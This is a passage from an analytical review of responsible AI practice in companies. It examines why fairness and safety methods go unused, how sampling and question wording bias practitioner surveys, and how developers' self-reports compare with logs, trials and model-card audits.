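The true rate is probably much higher than 5 per cent, because the complaint is common within some studies. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees, for example, saw a mismatch between incentives and their organisation's stated mission. But they all worked on responsible AI, so they had more occasion than most to notice when a company neglects it.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that researchers know much less about "non-champions", who encounter responsible AI issues in their jobs but are not already motivated to lead work on them. They may have different reasons for leaving methods unused. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of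 the company for racial bias in its algorithms. More time before launch would not lead him to run a fairness test, because he did not think there was a problem to find.

### Decoupling: policies that leave the work unchanged

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed a general explanation for gaps between an organisation's policies and its work. As Ali and colleagues describe the theory, organisations under outside pressure adopt formal policies to appear legitimate. Daily work may then continue as before, because managers do not watch it closely and the policies' goals are vague. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. For example, a school principal can announce a reform without being in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

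If a company publishes the principle "We test our models for bias" but a product team never runs a test, the policy is decoupled from practice. The team might instead run a fairness toolkit before every release and file a report that nobody with power over the launch reads. The company then follows its policy but achieves little of what the policy is for, which later researchers call means-ends decoupling. Such a team can truthfully say that it uses fairness methods regularly, so adoption can grow without any change to the products.

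Ali and colleagues cite Bromley and Powell's argument that means-ends decoupling is likely where outcomes are hard to measure and where employees champion a cause from outside the organisation. Both conditions hold in AI ethics. Outside demands for transparency also encourage decoupling, because a company that ignores its own published policy risks looking dishonest.

Decoupling doesn't require anyone to deceive the public, unlike "ethics washing", in which companies exaggerate their concern for ethics to protect their reputations. Ali and colleagues' interviewees did sometimes get products changed, usually by finding an ally or by presenting an ethical problem as a fault in the product. Such uneven results are to be expected if a company has a policy but relies on individuals to persuade others to follow it, whereas even these successes would be surprising if the policy were purely for show.

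### What moves companies towards use

Deng and colleagues identify four ways practitioners hope to win more support: making the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and pointing to regulation. The evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts of what persuades their leaders, so it can't show which approach works best.

Regulation can help before anyone enforces it, because practitioners cite forthcoming laws as well as existing ones to argue that the company needs safety and fairness work to operate in a regulated market. This argument works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Customer demand also helps. In two recent studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers showed that they wanted it.

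Concern about reputation was mainly fear of exposure. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Other practitioners presented the work as ordinary engineering. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, seldom said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study, worried about a project to identify people by their faces, persuaded managers to settle for checking whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task.

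Several studies in the review warn that arguments from profit lead to superficial compliance. Companies may adopt a fairness tool for public relations, or act ethically only where it suits the business. The face recognition project shows that a business argument can still change a product, but such arguments are weaker when preventing a harm is unprofitable. Suppose a product has a million customers who each bring in $10 a year, and it works badly for 5,000 of them. Even if all 5,000 left, the company would lose only $50,000 a year, so a $500,000 repair would take ten years to pay for itself. This calculation also leaves out people who are not customers, such as job applicants rejected by a client's model.

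A law can still require the repair, but it may also lead to surface compliance. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Vague laws encouraged companies to set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even when the companies' practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, instead of demanding more reports.

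### Do the unused methods work?

Companies might also have a good reason not to use these methods, since nobody has shown that they work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. The study counts checklists and documentation templates as tools, as well as software.

Most of the evaluations tested usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool, often with a few participants in a laboratory. They seldom tested effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool caused the intended change. For example, a template for documenting datasets might aim to reduce the misuse of data. A usability study can show that engineers fill it in easily. To test its effectiveness, researchers would have to find out whether the template reduced misuse in companies that adopted it.

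Berman and colleagues looked only at public documents, so companies may have unpublished evidence. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, and they had developed such tools, which makes their criticism more credible. Their criticism also supports an earlier argument by Schiff and colleagues that there were already too many tools and too little testing to show which ones worked where.

Some methods go unused for lack of evidence. Practitioners told Harvey and colleagues that they doubted whether public benchmarks measured the right thing, which is a sound reason to reject them. But lack of evidence does not explain the decisions that Widder and colleagues describe. The manager who refused to limit location tracking objected to the amount of work, and did not dispute that the fix would protect employees' privacy.

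Lack of proof that a method works is also a better reason to reject some methods than others. A checklist or template is useful only if it changes what people do, so a company can reasonably ask for evidence that it does. Comparing a model's error rates for different groups is a measurement, so a team can learn something about its model from it even if no study has shown that such comparisons improve products in general. The team needs suitable data and a metric that fits the decision, but if it has both, the lack of such a study is a poor reason not to make the comparison.

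Organisational obstacles also help to keep the evidence thin, because researchers need teams to use a tool on real work for months to learn whether it improves products, and few teams have the time. A large company could help to establish whether methods go unused because teams lack time or because they doubt the methods. It could give randomly chosen teams an extra two weeks before launch, with no instructions on how to use them. If those teams tested more than the others, lack of time was part of the cause. Otherwise, doubts about the methods, poor incentives and lack of interest would become more likely explanations.

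### A dispute about the gap itself

In all these explanations, a company starts with a principle and then fails to put it into practice. In a November 2026 paper, Do-Ngoc and Carmel reject that premise. They studied AI for combating human trafficking because people in the field are strongly committed to a social purpose, so commercial pressure cannot easily account for all the differences in what they do. People who share that purpose can still disagree about what it requires. Someone in law enforcement may prioritise detection and evidence, while someone who supports survivors may put safety and care first.

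Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace how a concern comes to affect a system. Someone has to notice it, judge that it matters, have room to act, and get the result built into the software or the rules for its use. A concern can be lost at any of these steps, including before anyone recognises it as ethical. For example, some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Developers may see the choice of features as purely technical and not notice that it affects whom the police investigate. If the labels in the test data reflect the same assumption, running every test a fairness toolkit recommends would not reveal the mistake.

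This account mostly adds to the organisational explanations rather than replacing them. The engineer who wanted to limit location tracking had noticed the problem, judged it serious and proposed a solution, but his manager refused to pay for it. It is reasonable to describe such cases as a gap between what people believe they should do and what their company lets them do. More time and authority would have helped that engineer, but they would not help a developer who has never considered that an advertisement might come from a sex worker who is not a victim. For this reason, Do-Ngoc and Carmel want the knowledge of affected communities to inform the design of these systems.

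## How recruitment and questions shape the answers

Developers who see no ethical problems in their models are unlikely to answer an email requesting an hour-long interview about such problems. Studies of practitioners therefore tend to miss these developers, which can change the results considerably.

### From all practitioners to those quoted

A practitioner's words appear in a paper only if researchers can reach the person, the employer allows the conversation, the person agrees to it and finishes it, and nobody withdraws the quotation. At each step, some kinds of people are more likely to drop out than others.

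Snowball sampling recruits people through acquaintances, who often share interests. An engineer who runs fairness tests probably knows others who do, and will pass the invitation on to them. Holstein and colleagues also tried to interview people in different roles on the same team to compare their accounts. As a result, six of their 35 interviewees came from a single team working on language technology. If that team had adopted a toolkit, one decision could have appeared in the results as six users. For counting, the study is closer to a sample of 25 teams than of 35 people.

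Some people who would like to talk may not be free to. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say in public. Speaking off the record is one way round such limits. Qureshi, summarising a podcast episode, mentions an interviewer who has held long off-the-record conversations with frontier lab researchers. But readers can't check what unnamed people said in conversations that can't be quoted.

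Where staff need their employer's approval to take part, the sample probably leans towards companies with good practices to report. A manager has more reason to approve an interview about a good testing programme than about the lack of one, and an employee with criticisms may prefer not to ask. Large companies can also refuse outright, as two multinationals did when Bieringer and colleagues approached them about security.

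People who do take part may leave out the most sensitive matters. In their 2023 study of fairness work across roles, Deng and colleagues promised not to ask for confidential information and let participants skip any question. Such promises protect participants, but they make it less likely that anyone will describe an event such as a failed test just before a launch. Even with these protections, only six people attended the workshops after 42 responded to a second call for participants, which the researchers thought might reflect the sensitivity of the subject.

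Holstein and colleagues let interviewees check their quotations before publication. Interviewees who can do this are most likely to remove remarks that identify a product or embarrass an employer, and those may be the most informative remarks in the interview. Readers can judge the effect only if researchers report how many quotations interviewees withdrew.

Four of the five researchers in that study worked at Microsoft. Practitioners may speak more freely to someone who understands their products, or less freely to someone who might know their manager. Because the team promised not to link findings to particular companies, readers can't tell whether any Microsoft employees took part, or compare their answers with those of other participants. The risk of guarded answers is greater when a company surveys its own staff, as Anthropic has done, because respondents may worry about who will see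 what they say.

### How selection changes a percentage

Suppose 300 of 1,000 practitioners use a method, and users are twice as likely as non-users to take part in a study about it.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| All practitioners | 300 | 700 |
| Chance of taking part | 10% | 5% |
| Participants | 30 | 35 |

In the study, 30 of 65 participants, or 46 per cent, use the method, although the true share is 30 per cent. In general, if *p* is the true share of users and users are *r* times as likely as non-users to take part, the expected share of users in the sample is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 2, so the expected share is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 per cent.

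Inviting more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If the study invited 10,000 practitioners, it would have 300 users and 350 non-users, so the share of users would still be 46 per cent.

Small differences at each step multiply, so they can easily produce a twofold difference overall. If users are 1.25 times as likely as non-users to be within the researchers' reach, 1.3 times as likely to agree and 1.25 times as likely to finish, they are about twice as likely to end up in the sample.

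Recruitment can also make a method look less widely used than it is. A study of why tools fail may attract people who gave up on them, as Harvey and colleagues suspected of their own study of public tests. If 30 per cent of practitioners used a method, but non-users were twice as likely to take part, users would make up only 18 per cent of the sample. Researchers could get some idea of the bias by asking one question of everyone who declines to take part, such as whether their team used the method before its last release. Even if some people didn't answer, the replies would be better than a guess.

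### What 3 in 26 can tell us

Small samples add a second kind of uncertainty. In the main text of their 2025 study, Boufaied and colleagues report that three of 26 participants used explicit fairness metrics, which is 11.5 per cent. The usual textbook formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval would give a range from about −1 to 24 per cent, and a negative share of practitioners is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains the true rates for which a result like 3 in 26 would not be surprising, and its limits are

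(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *x* is the observed share, *n* is the number of participants and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *x* = 3/26 and *n* = 26, the centre is 16.5 per cent and the limits are 12.5 points on either side, so the interval runs from about 4 to 29 per cent. The summary table in the same paper, which gives two users instead of three, would put it at about 2 to 24 per cent.

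So the result is consistent with anywhere from one practitioner in 25 to more than a quarter using explicit metrics. Both intervals assume that the researchers drew the 26 people at random from all practitioners, but they recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts. Leaving fairness out of the invitation removed one likely source of bias, but the formula doesn't account for any others that remain.

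### What interviews are for

Qualitative researchers want to learn how a practice comes about and what forms it takes, so a random sample would often serve them worse than one chosen for variety. Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed remembered a task that explicitly involved attacks on models, and that person worked for a defence contractor. One case in 21 is weak evidence of how common such tasks are, but the contrast with the other 20 suggests that people learn about these attacks when their clients ask for protection. A researcher who wanted to pursue the idea would interview more people who work for defence contractors.

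A single case can also disprove a general claim. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study proposed a way to limit location tracking, but his manager refused to pay for it. However unusual his experience was, it shows that a lack of tools for finding harms is not the only reason developers leave them in place.

The choice of interviewees can distort a study's explanations as well as its estimates of how common a practice is. The people Deng and colleagues interviewed had all worked on fairness, so they can explain how they win over colleagues, but they know much less about why most of those colleagues never start working on it. A company that forbids its employees to give research interviews may also have practices, good or bad, that participants from other companies have never seen.

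Several of the studies stay within these limits. Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not generalise to wider professions, and Holstein and colleagues used a survey to judge how widespread their themes were. Bieringer and colleagues needed only a couple of cases to show that some teams use defences without recognising them as defences.

Other claims go further than the interviews allow, such as Hopkins and Booth's claim about the concern of "nearly every" organisation and Gao and colleagues' claim about a consistent understanding of AI safety. The counts by Boufaied and colleagues are acceptable as a description of 26 people, but they don't support the claim that 12 per cent of practitioners in general use fairness metrics.

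### How the wording changes the answer

An invitation headed "Responsible AI survey" affects who replies and what they say, because respondents can see from the heading which answers will sound good. Boenisch and colleagues suspected this of their own survey.

Whether researchers should define a term depends on what they want to know. Holstein and colleagues left "fairness" open in their first interviews because they wanted to hear what product managers took it to mean. They gave anyone who asked a broad definition that covered any case where a system performs differently for different groups "in ways that may be considered undesirable". This approach suits exploratory interviews but works poorly for counting how many teams use a method. If a survey asks "Does your team do fairness testing?" without defining it, a team that measures only overall accuracy may answer yes, while one that compares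 error rates for men and women may answer no.

Follow-up questions can change an answer too. When product managers could recall no fairness problems, Holstein and colleagues asked whether some might exist undetected, and whether their teams had met any other surprising issues. Some managers then realised they had relevant experiences. A questionnaire would have recorded only their first answer. But persistent questions can encourage people to find what the interviewer is looking for. Deng and colleagues asked participants whether there had been "disagreements or tensions" between people from different disciplines. This is a reasonable way to learn what such tensions are like, but the answers are a poor guide to how often they arise.

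The form of a question affects the answers as much as its wording does. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an analysis that sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers by topic. Most were about everyday uses of AI, and malicious use, which topped the table, made up only 10.6 per cent. The article contrasts this with headlines about "probabilities of doom". Both kinds of result can be accurate, because a researcher might mention fraud when asked for a concern and still put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent when asked for a number. For the same reason, the share of interviewees who bring up a problem unprompted usually underestimates how many have it.

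Answer options can hide differences that matter. If the choices are "always", "sometimes" and "never", a team that tested one model three years ago and a team that tests nine out of every ten releases will both choose "sometimes". A survey whose options come from interviews, like the one by Holstein and colleagues, also misses any problem that no interviewee raised, unless respondents write it in.

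Questions about "your company" can also overstate how widely a method is used. In a company with 40 product teams of equal size, one team might test its models for fairness. If every employee has heard of that team, they can all truthfully answer that the company does fairness testing, and the survey will show 100 per cent use. Asking each employee about their own team's last release would show 2.5 per cent. A question about the company also makes large employers look better, because someone there is more likely to use the method.

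It would be better to ask, "Think of the last model your team released. Before the release, did anyone compare its error rates for different groups of people?" The question needs separate answer options for "I don't know" and for models that have nothing to do with people. A follow-up could ask which groups the team compared and what it did with the result. Someone's last project may be unusual for them, but over many respondents such differences should roughly cancel out.

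### The claim that 82 per cent stayed silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky.

The statement behind the 82 per cent figure is much broader than the headline. An engineer who kept quiet when a sales presentation exaggerated a product's accuracy would count, even if the product was harmless. Because the answers don't distinguish between kinds of concern, the share who stayed silent about safety could be anything from almost none to the full 82 per cent. A single occasion was also enough, so someone who raised 50 concerns and withheld one would count as silent.

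Mousicos adds that 54 per cent said they had stayed silent more than once. If that is a share of all respondents, another 28 per cent had stayed silent only once. If it is a share of those who had stayed silent, 44 per cent of all respondents had done so more than once. Either way, "stay quiet" suggests a habit that many of those who had stayed silent may not have.

It is harder to say who answered. The web address of Movchan's blog post refers to "the people building AI", which could include a researcher at a frontier lab, a programmer at a start-up, or a product manager who has never trained a model. Fear of losing equity or vesting (the gradual release of promised shares) was a reason for silence for 40 per cent, which suggests that many respondents worked for companies that pay staff partly in shares. Mousicos's headline, summary and account of the 82 per cent do not give the number of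 respondents, the method of recruitment or the source of funding.

The number of respondents may matter least. The Wilson interval for the share who had stayed silent about concerns would run from about 69 to 90 per cent with 50 respondents, and from 78 to 85 per cent with 500. Moderate selection would not overturn the finding that most had stayed silent, because the true share would be below half only if silent people were more than about 4.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else. But a survey that circulated among people worried about AI could come close to that. Seventy-two per cent of respondents said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. This may reflect opinion across the industry, or the survey may have attracted people with more concerns to be silent about. These calculations don't help if the respondents did not build AI, so readers need to know how Movchan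 found them and checked their jobs.

Movchan is a British public relations firm that sells press coverage, so it has a reason to publish a number that journalists will repeat. It would also help to know whether the firm or a client paid for the survey. The firm's recent record is another reason to ask for documentation. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that Movchan had pitched stories to journalists under the names of invented publicists. The portrait of one, "June Barton", still carried the watermark of a website that generates faces.

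The founder, Nadya Movchan, said the names and pictures had come with email accounts the firm had bought a few months earlier as a stopgap. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation, because a freelance journalist had found one of the pitches in her inbox from the previous October. This is a reason not to take the survey's missing details on trust, though it doesn't show that the survey is false.

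Another survey produced a much lower figure for a similar-sounding question. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports research by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally. Both figures could be right, because this survey asked people who used AI at work, and did not necessarily build it, how safe they felt, while Movchan's asked its respondents whether they had ever kept quiet. Fortune (2026), describing what appears to be the same survey as HRreview, reports a sample of 2,400 knowledge workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe, half of them senior executives. A percentage for the whole sample would give executives far more weight than they have in any workforce.

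Publishing the details that readers need is not hard. Talker Research released the list of questions for *AI won't steal your stapler* (2026) and defined its sample as 2,000 American office workers who had used AI in the previous two years. Readers can tell from that definition that the survey can't show what share of office workers use AI. Disclosure lets readers see where a sample might be unrepresentative, though it doesn't correct the problem.

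As reported, the Movchan figure shows only that most respondents said they had at least once found it too risky to raise a concern about an AI product's safety, abilities or accuracy. That fits what Widder and colleagues heard from software engineers who feared for their jobs. The figure can't show how many AI workers keep quiet about safety, how serious their concerns were, or whether silence is more common in AI than in other industries.

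### Questions to ask of any practitioner study

- Who could have ended up in the sample, and who had no chance of doing so?
- How many people did the researchers invite, and how many agreed, finished and withdrew quotations?
- Did the invitation reveal the subject, and would people who use the method have had more reason to reply than people who don't?
- Who paid for the study, who employs the researchers, and did any employer choose the participants or approve the text?
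- What was the exact question, and could two people who do the same work answer it differently?
- Were respondents describing their own last project or their whole company?
- Is the claim about how something happens or how often? If it is about how often, how many people answered, from how many separate teams, and how wide is the interval?

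## Comparing what practitioners say with what can be observed

A survey with a representative sample and well-worded questions can still produce wrong figures, because respondents may not know what their team does or may not want to say. A few studies have checked people's statements against logs, measured times or documents. Most of these studies cover other kinds of work, so they are indirect evidence about AI safety methods, but they show roughly how large the errors can be.

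### Whether the errors raise or lower reported use

Memory errors can raise or lower the reported figures. An engineer who ran one fairness test three years ago may forget it, which lowers the number of people who report having tried a method. But if the question covers only the past year, the engineer may remember the test as more recent than it was and wrongly count it. Poor memory probably raises the reported rate of regular use, because someone who answers from a general impression, such as "we usually test", is likely to overlook releases that went out untested.

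Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker or employer look good, usually raises the reported use of safety and fairness methods, since people are often reluctant to admit that they released a model without testing it. But a responsible AI specialist who wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress how little the company does.

When practitioners and researchers understand a term differently, reported use can be too high or too low. "Red teaming" might mean a month of attacks by specialists or an afternoon in which two developers type rude questions into a chatbot. If the researcher means the former, a yes from those two developers inflates the count. Practitioners who use defences without recognising them as defences won't report them, which makes the count too low.

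Engineers who answer for a whole company probably understate its use of safety and fairness methods, because they may not know about other teams' work. For example, they may not know that the legal department paid for an outside audit. Executives probably overstate it, because they know the policy but may not know how many teams ignore it.

Employees will report less use of these methods than there is if confidentiality stops them from mentioning internal tools or tests of unreleased products. But confidentiality can also make a company look more careful than it is, because it hides failed tests and the fact that some tests were never run.

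These errors need not cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of teams that use a method say so, and that 20 per cent of teams that don't use it also say they do. If 10 of 100 teams use the method, 9 of them will say yes, along with 18 of the other 90. The survey result will be 27 per cent, nearly three times the true figure. If 60 teams use it, 54 of them and 8 of the others will say yes, so the result will be 62 per cent, close to the true 60. If *p* is the true share of users, *s* is the share of users who say yes and *f* is the share of non-users who say yes, the reported share is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). False claims of use therefore matter most for rare methods, such as explicit fairness metrics in the studies from 2019 and 2025. Asking more questions of the same kind can't establish the real values of *s* and *f*.

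### The argument that talk is a poor guide to conduct

Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, argue that sociologists too often infer what people do from what they say, a mistake they call the attitudinal fallacy. In one of their examples, from the 1930s, the researcher Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, they were refused service only once. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

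In that case people behaved better than they said they would. Employers in a study by Pager and Quillian behaved worse. Judging by their survey answers about an imaginary applicant, a Black man with a criminal record had a 61.7 per cent chance of a call back, but when such men actually applied, the rate was 14.7 per cent. Because the error can go either way, researchers can't correct for it by always adjusting answers downward.

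Jerolmack and Khan argue that what people do depends heavily on the situation, and that an interview is a different situation from the one being discussed. They don't think people are mainly lying. A developer may sincerely tell a researcher that a fairness problem would be a reason to delay a launch, and then say nothing about such a problem when a manager is waiting for the product.

Both examples concern what people would do, whereas practitioner studies often ask what people have done. A closer parallel is a study of factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had observed them concluded that, largely without realising it, they were answering a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves attending or how often they ought to attend. Practitioners asked "How often does your team test for bias?" may well do the same.

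The two sociologists ask researchers either to make clear that they are studying what people say, or to show that similar statements have predicted behaviour. In studies of voting, for example, the correlation between what people say and what they do is as high as 0.85. They also accept that interviews can reveal what people want and expect, help to reconstruct past events, and cover practices that a researcher can't observe. These concessions matter for research on AI companies, which seldom let observers in.

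The article drew several replies. Cerulo's *Reassessing the Problem* (2014) made three suggestions for moderating the critique, and the subtitle of *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) calls for many methods. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, object that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question. They use interviews to learn how people classify the world, what they think is possible and how they judge one another. They add that watching people act does not reveal their reasons. An observer might see a team launch a model without a fairness test, but would have to ask the team whether it lacked data, had never heard of such tests, or had orders to hurry.

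This is a good defence of using interviews to study reasons, but not of using them to count how many teams use a method. Lamont and Swidler say that researchers on sensitive subjects should estimate how inaccurate their data are and check whether the errors differ between groups. They cite research in Africa in which women exaggerated their poverty and men exaggerated their wealth. Similarly, if staff at large companies overstated their testing more than staff at startups did, a survey could show a difference where none exists.

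### How much developers thought they tested

The largest comparison of developers' beliefs with their behaviour concerns ordinary software tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) covers 2,443 people who installed an add-on to the program they wrote code in. Over two and a half years, the add-ons recorded when users read, changed or ran tests. Most used WatchDog, which also invited them to answer a survey when they registered a project.

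On average, developers estimated that they would spend about half their time on tests, but they spent 28 per cent, according to WatchDog's logs. Students in an earlier study overestimated their testing threefold. The developers gave their estimates when they registered a project, so the error combines poor prediction with mistaken beliefs about their habits. WatchDog also showed users how much they tested, and its creators had advertised this feature to attract people interested in testing, so the average developer may test even less than these users did.

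The researchers also checked whether projects had the tests that developers claimed. Among projects that should have had tests written with JUnit, a standard tool for the Java language, they detected such tests in only 43 per cent. But many users had contributed little data. When the researchers limited the analysis to 88 sessions from each person who had recorded at least that many, the figure rose to 73 per cent. Much of the apparent false reporting was probably due to observing people for too short a time.

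The gap was wider for test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Only 12 per cent of the projects whose developers claimed to work this way showed any sign of it, and then only to a small degree. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions. Beller and colleagues used a strict definition and acknowledge that the field has no agreed one. Some developers told them that they skipped a required test run when they already knew the result. A developer who usually writes tests early might sincerely call this test-driven development.

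The add-ons did not record tests that developers ran from a command line or on a shared server, or the work of dedicated testers. If developers included these in their estimates, some of the gap between 50 and 28 per cent isn't an error. Beller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should be wary of unchecked survey answers from developers, especially developers they don't know.

### How much faster developers thought AI made them

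In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared how much time developers thought AI saved them with how long their tasks took. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, as METR (2026) restates the result.

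These developers were describing their recent work and had little obvious reason to flatter an employer. But the question was difficult because it required comparing the time they took with the time the same task would have taken without AI, which they had not observed.

The slowdown itself is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, which covered more than 800 tasks:

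| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment lost the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. Selection can therefore distort an experiment as badly as a survey. Participants who worked on something else while an AI agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task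 had taken.

None of this changes the finding that the 16 developers misjudged their speed in early 2025, although the sample was small. People may still be able to judge which tasks a tool helps with more, even if they can't judge how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis of the later data, estimated a 12 per cent speed-up for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6 per cent overall.

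Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI multiplied the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Two of the value questions were meant to produce equivalent answers but did not. The survey figures can't be compared directly with the experiment's results, because the respondents were different people with newer tools, and only about 2 per cent of those METR emailed replied.

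METR (2026) looked more closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR recommends defining the quantity being measured more carefully and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers.

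A developer who says that a fairness review improved a product, or that red teaming delayed it by a month, is likewise comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Developers rarely see the same product built both with and without these methods, so there is no reason to expect their answers to be more accurate than those in METR's study. The study's 40-point error can't be applied to these statements, however, because METR studied speed rather than safety.

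### What developers write in model cards

Documentation leaves more public evidence than any other safety method. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that explains how developers trained and tested the model, what it is for and where it may fail. On Hugging Face, each card is a public text file, so researchers can count what cards contain without asking developers.

An internal Hugging Face study found that users had the most trouble writing the sections of model cards on a model's limitations and uses. Many developers say they document their work, including most of the downstream developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed.

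*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed every model repository on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 repositories, 32,111 had a model card, or about 43 per cent (the paper gives 44.2 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts). Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so most downloads came with documentation even though most models had none. The share of downloads is more relevant to users, since many of the unused repositories may have been experiments.

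Having a card did not mean that the card was complete:

| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, top 100 models by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Limitations sections were rare, which fits users' reports that they are hard to write. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because evaluation sections were even rarer and the Hugging Face study did not list them among the hardest to write. Evaluation sections may be rare because a developer can describe the training from memory or from a settings file, but can report test results only if somebody has tested the model.

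Some of the completed sections contained little about safety. Only 30.1 per cent of limitations sections discussed problems with the data, and 27.2 per cent discussed problems with the model. Some contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production. Evaluation sections that reported results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which hides differences between groups.

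A completed section also doesn't prove that a person thought about the subject. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come from software that builds a model and writes part of its card. A year later, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected cards for the most downloaded models and found them mostly incomplete, and some were slightly altered copies of other cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a language model to write cards from the material in a model's repository, and many more sections came out empty when the paper describing the model was withheld. A full card written this way shows that information about the model existed, but not that its developers used the card to reflect on risks.

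Writing a model card can be quick when the information already exists. As part of the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. This suggests that many popular models lacked cards even though someone could have written a useful one in under an hour. However, 40 minutes is too short to run a thorough set of new tests, so the result doesn't show that developers could fill every gap that quickly.

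*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 per cent covered evaluation metrics, model architecture and computing requirements. About 60 per cent mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's decisions. The figure for evaluation is much higher than the 15 per cent Liang and colleagues found, but the studies used different methods, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. Liang and colleagues searched tens of thousands of cards for section keywords, while the newer study graded a small selection by category, and a card can mention a metric without having an evaluation section. In both studies, technical details were more common than information about safety.

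Neither count can be matched to what particular practitioners told interviewers. Hugging Face users include students and hobbyists as well as company staff, and companies keep many of their models elsewhere. Researchers could easily make a direct comparison by asking people who had uploaded a model whether its card described the model's limitations, and then reading the card.

### Using a tool without understanding it

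Logs and documents may confirm that someone used a method without showing whether they used it well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) investigated this by watching data scientists use two interpretability tools, which chart how much each input, such as age or education, influences a model's predictions.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received one of the tools, a tutorial, and a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built in six common problems, most of them in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that being 38 was a strong sign of a high income, and the tool's chart had a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others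 was unsure why it was there but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

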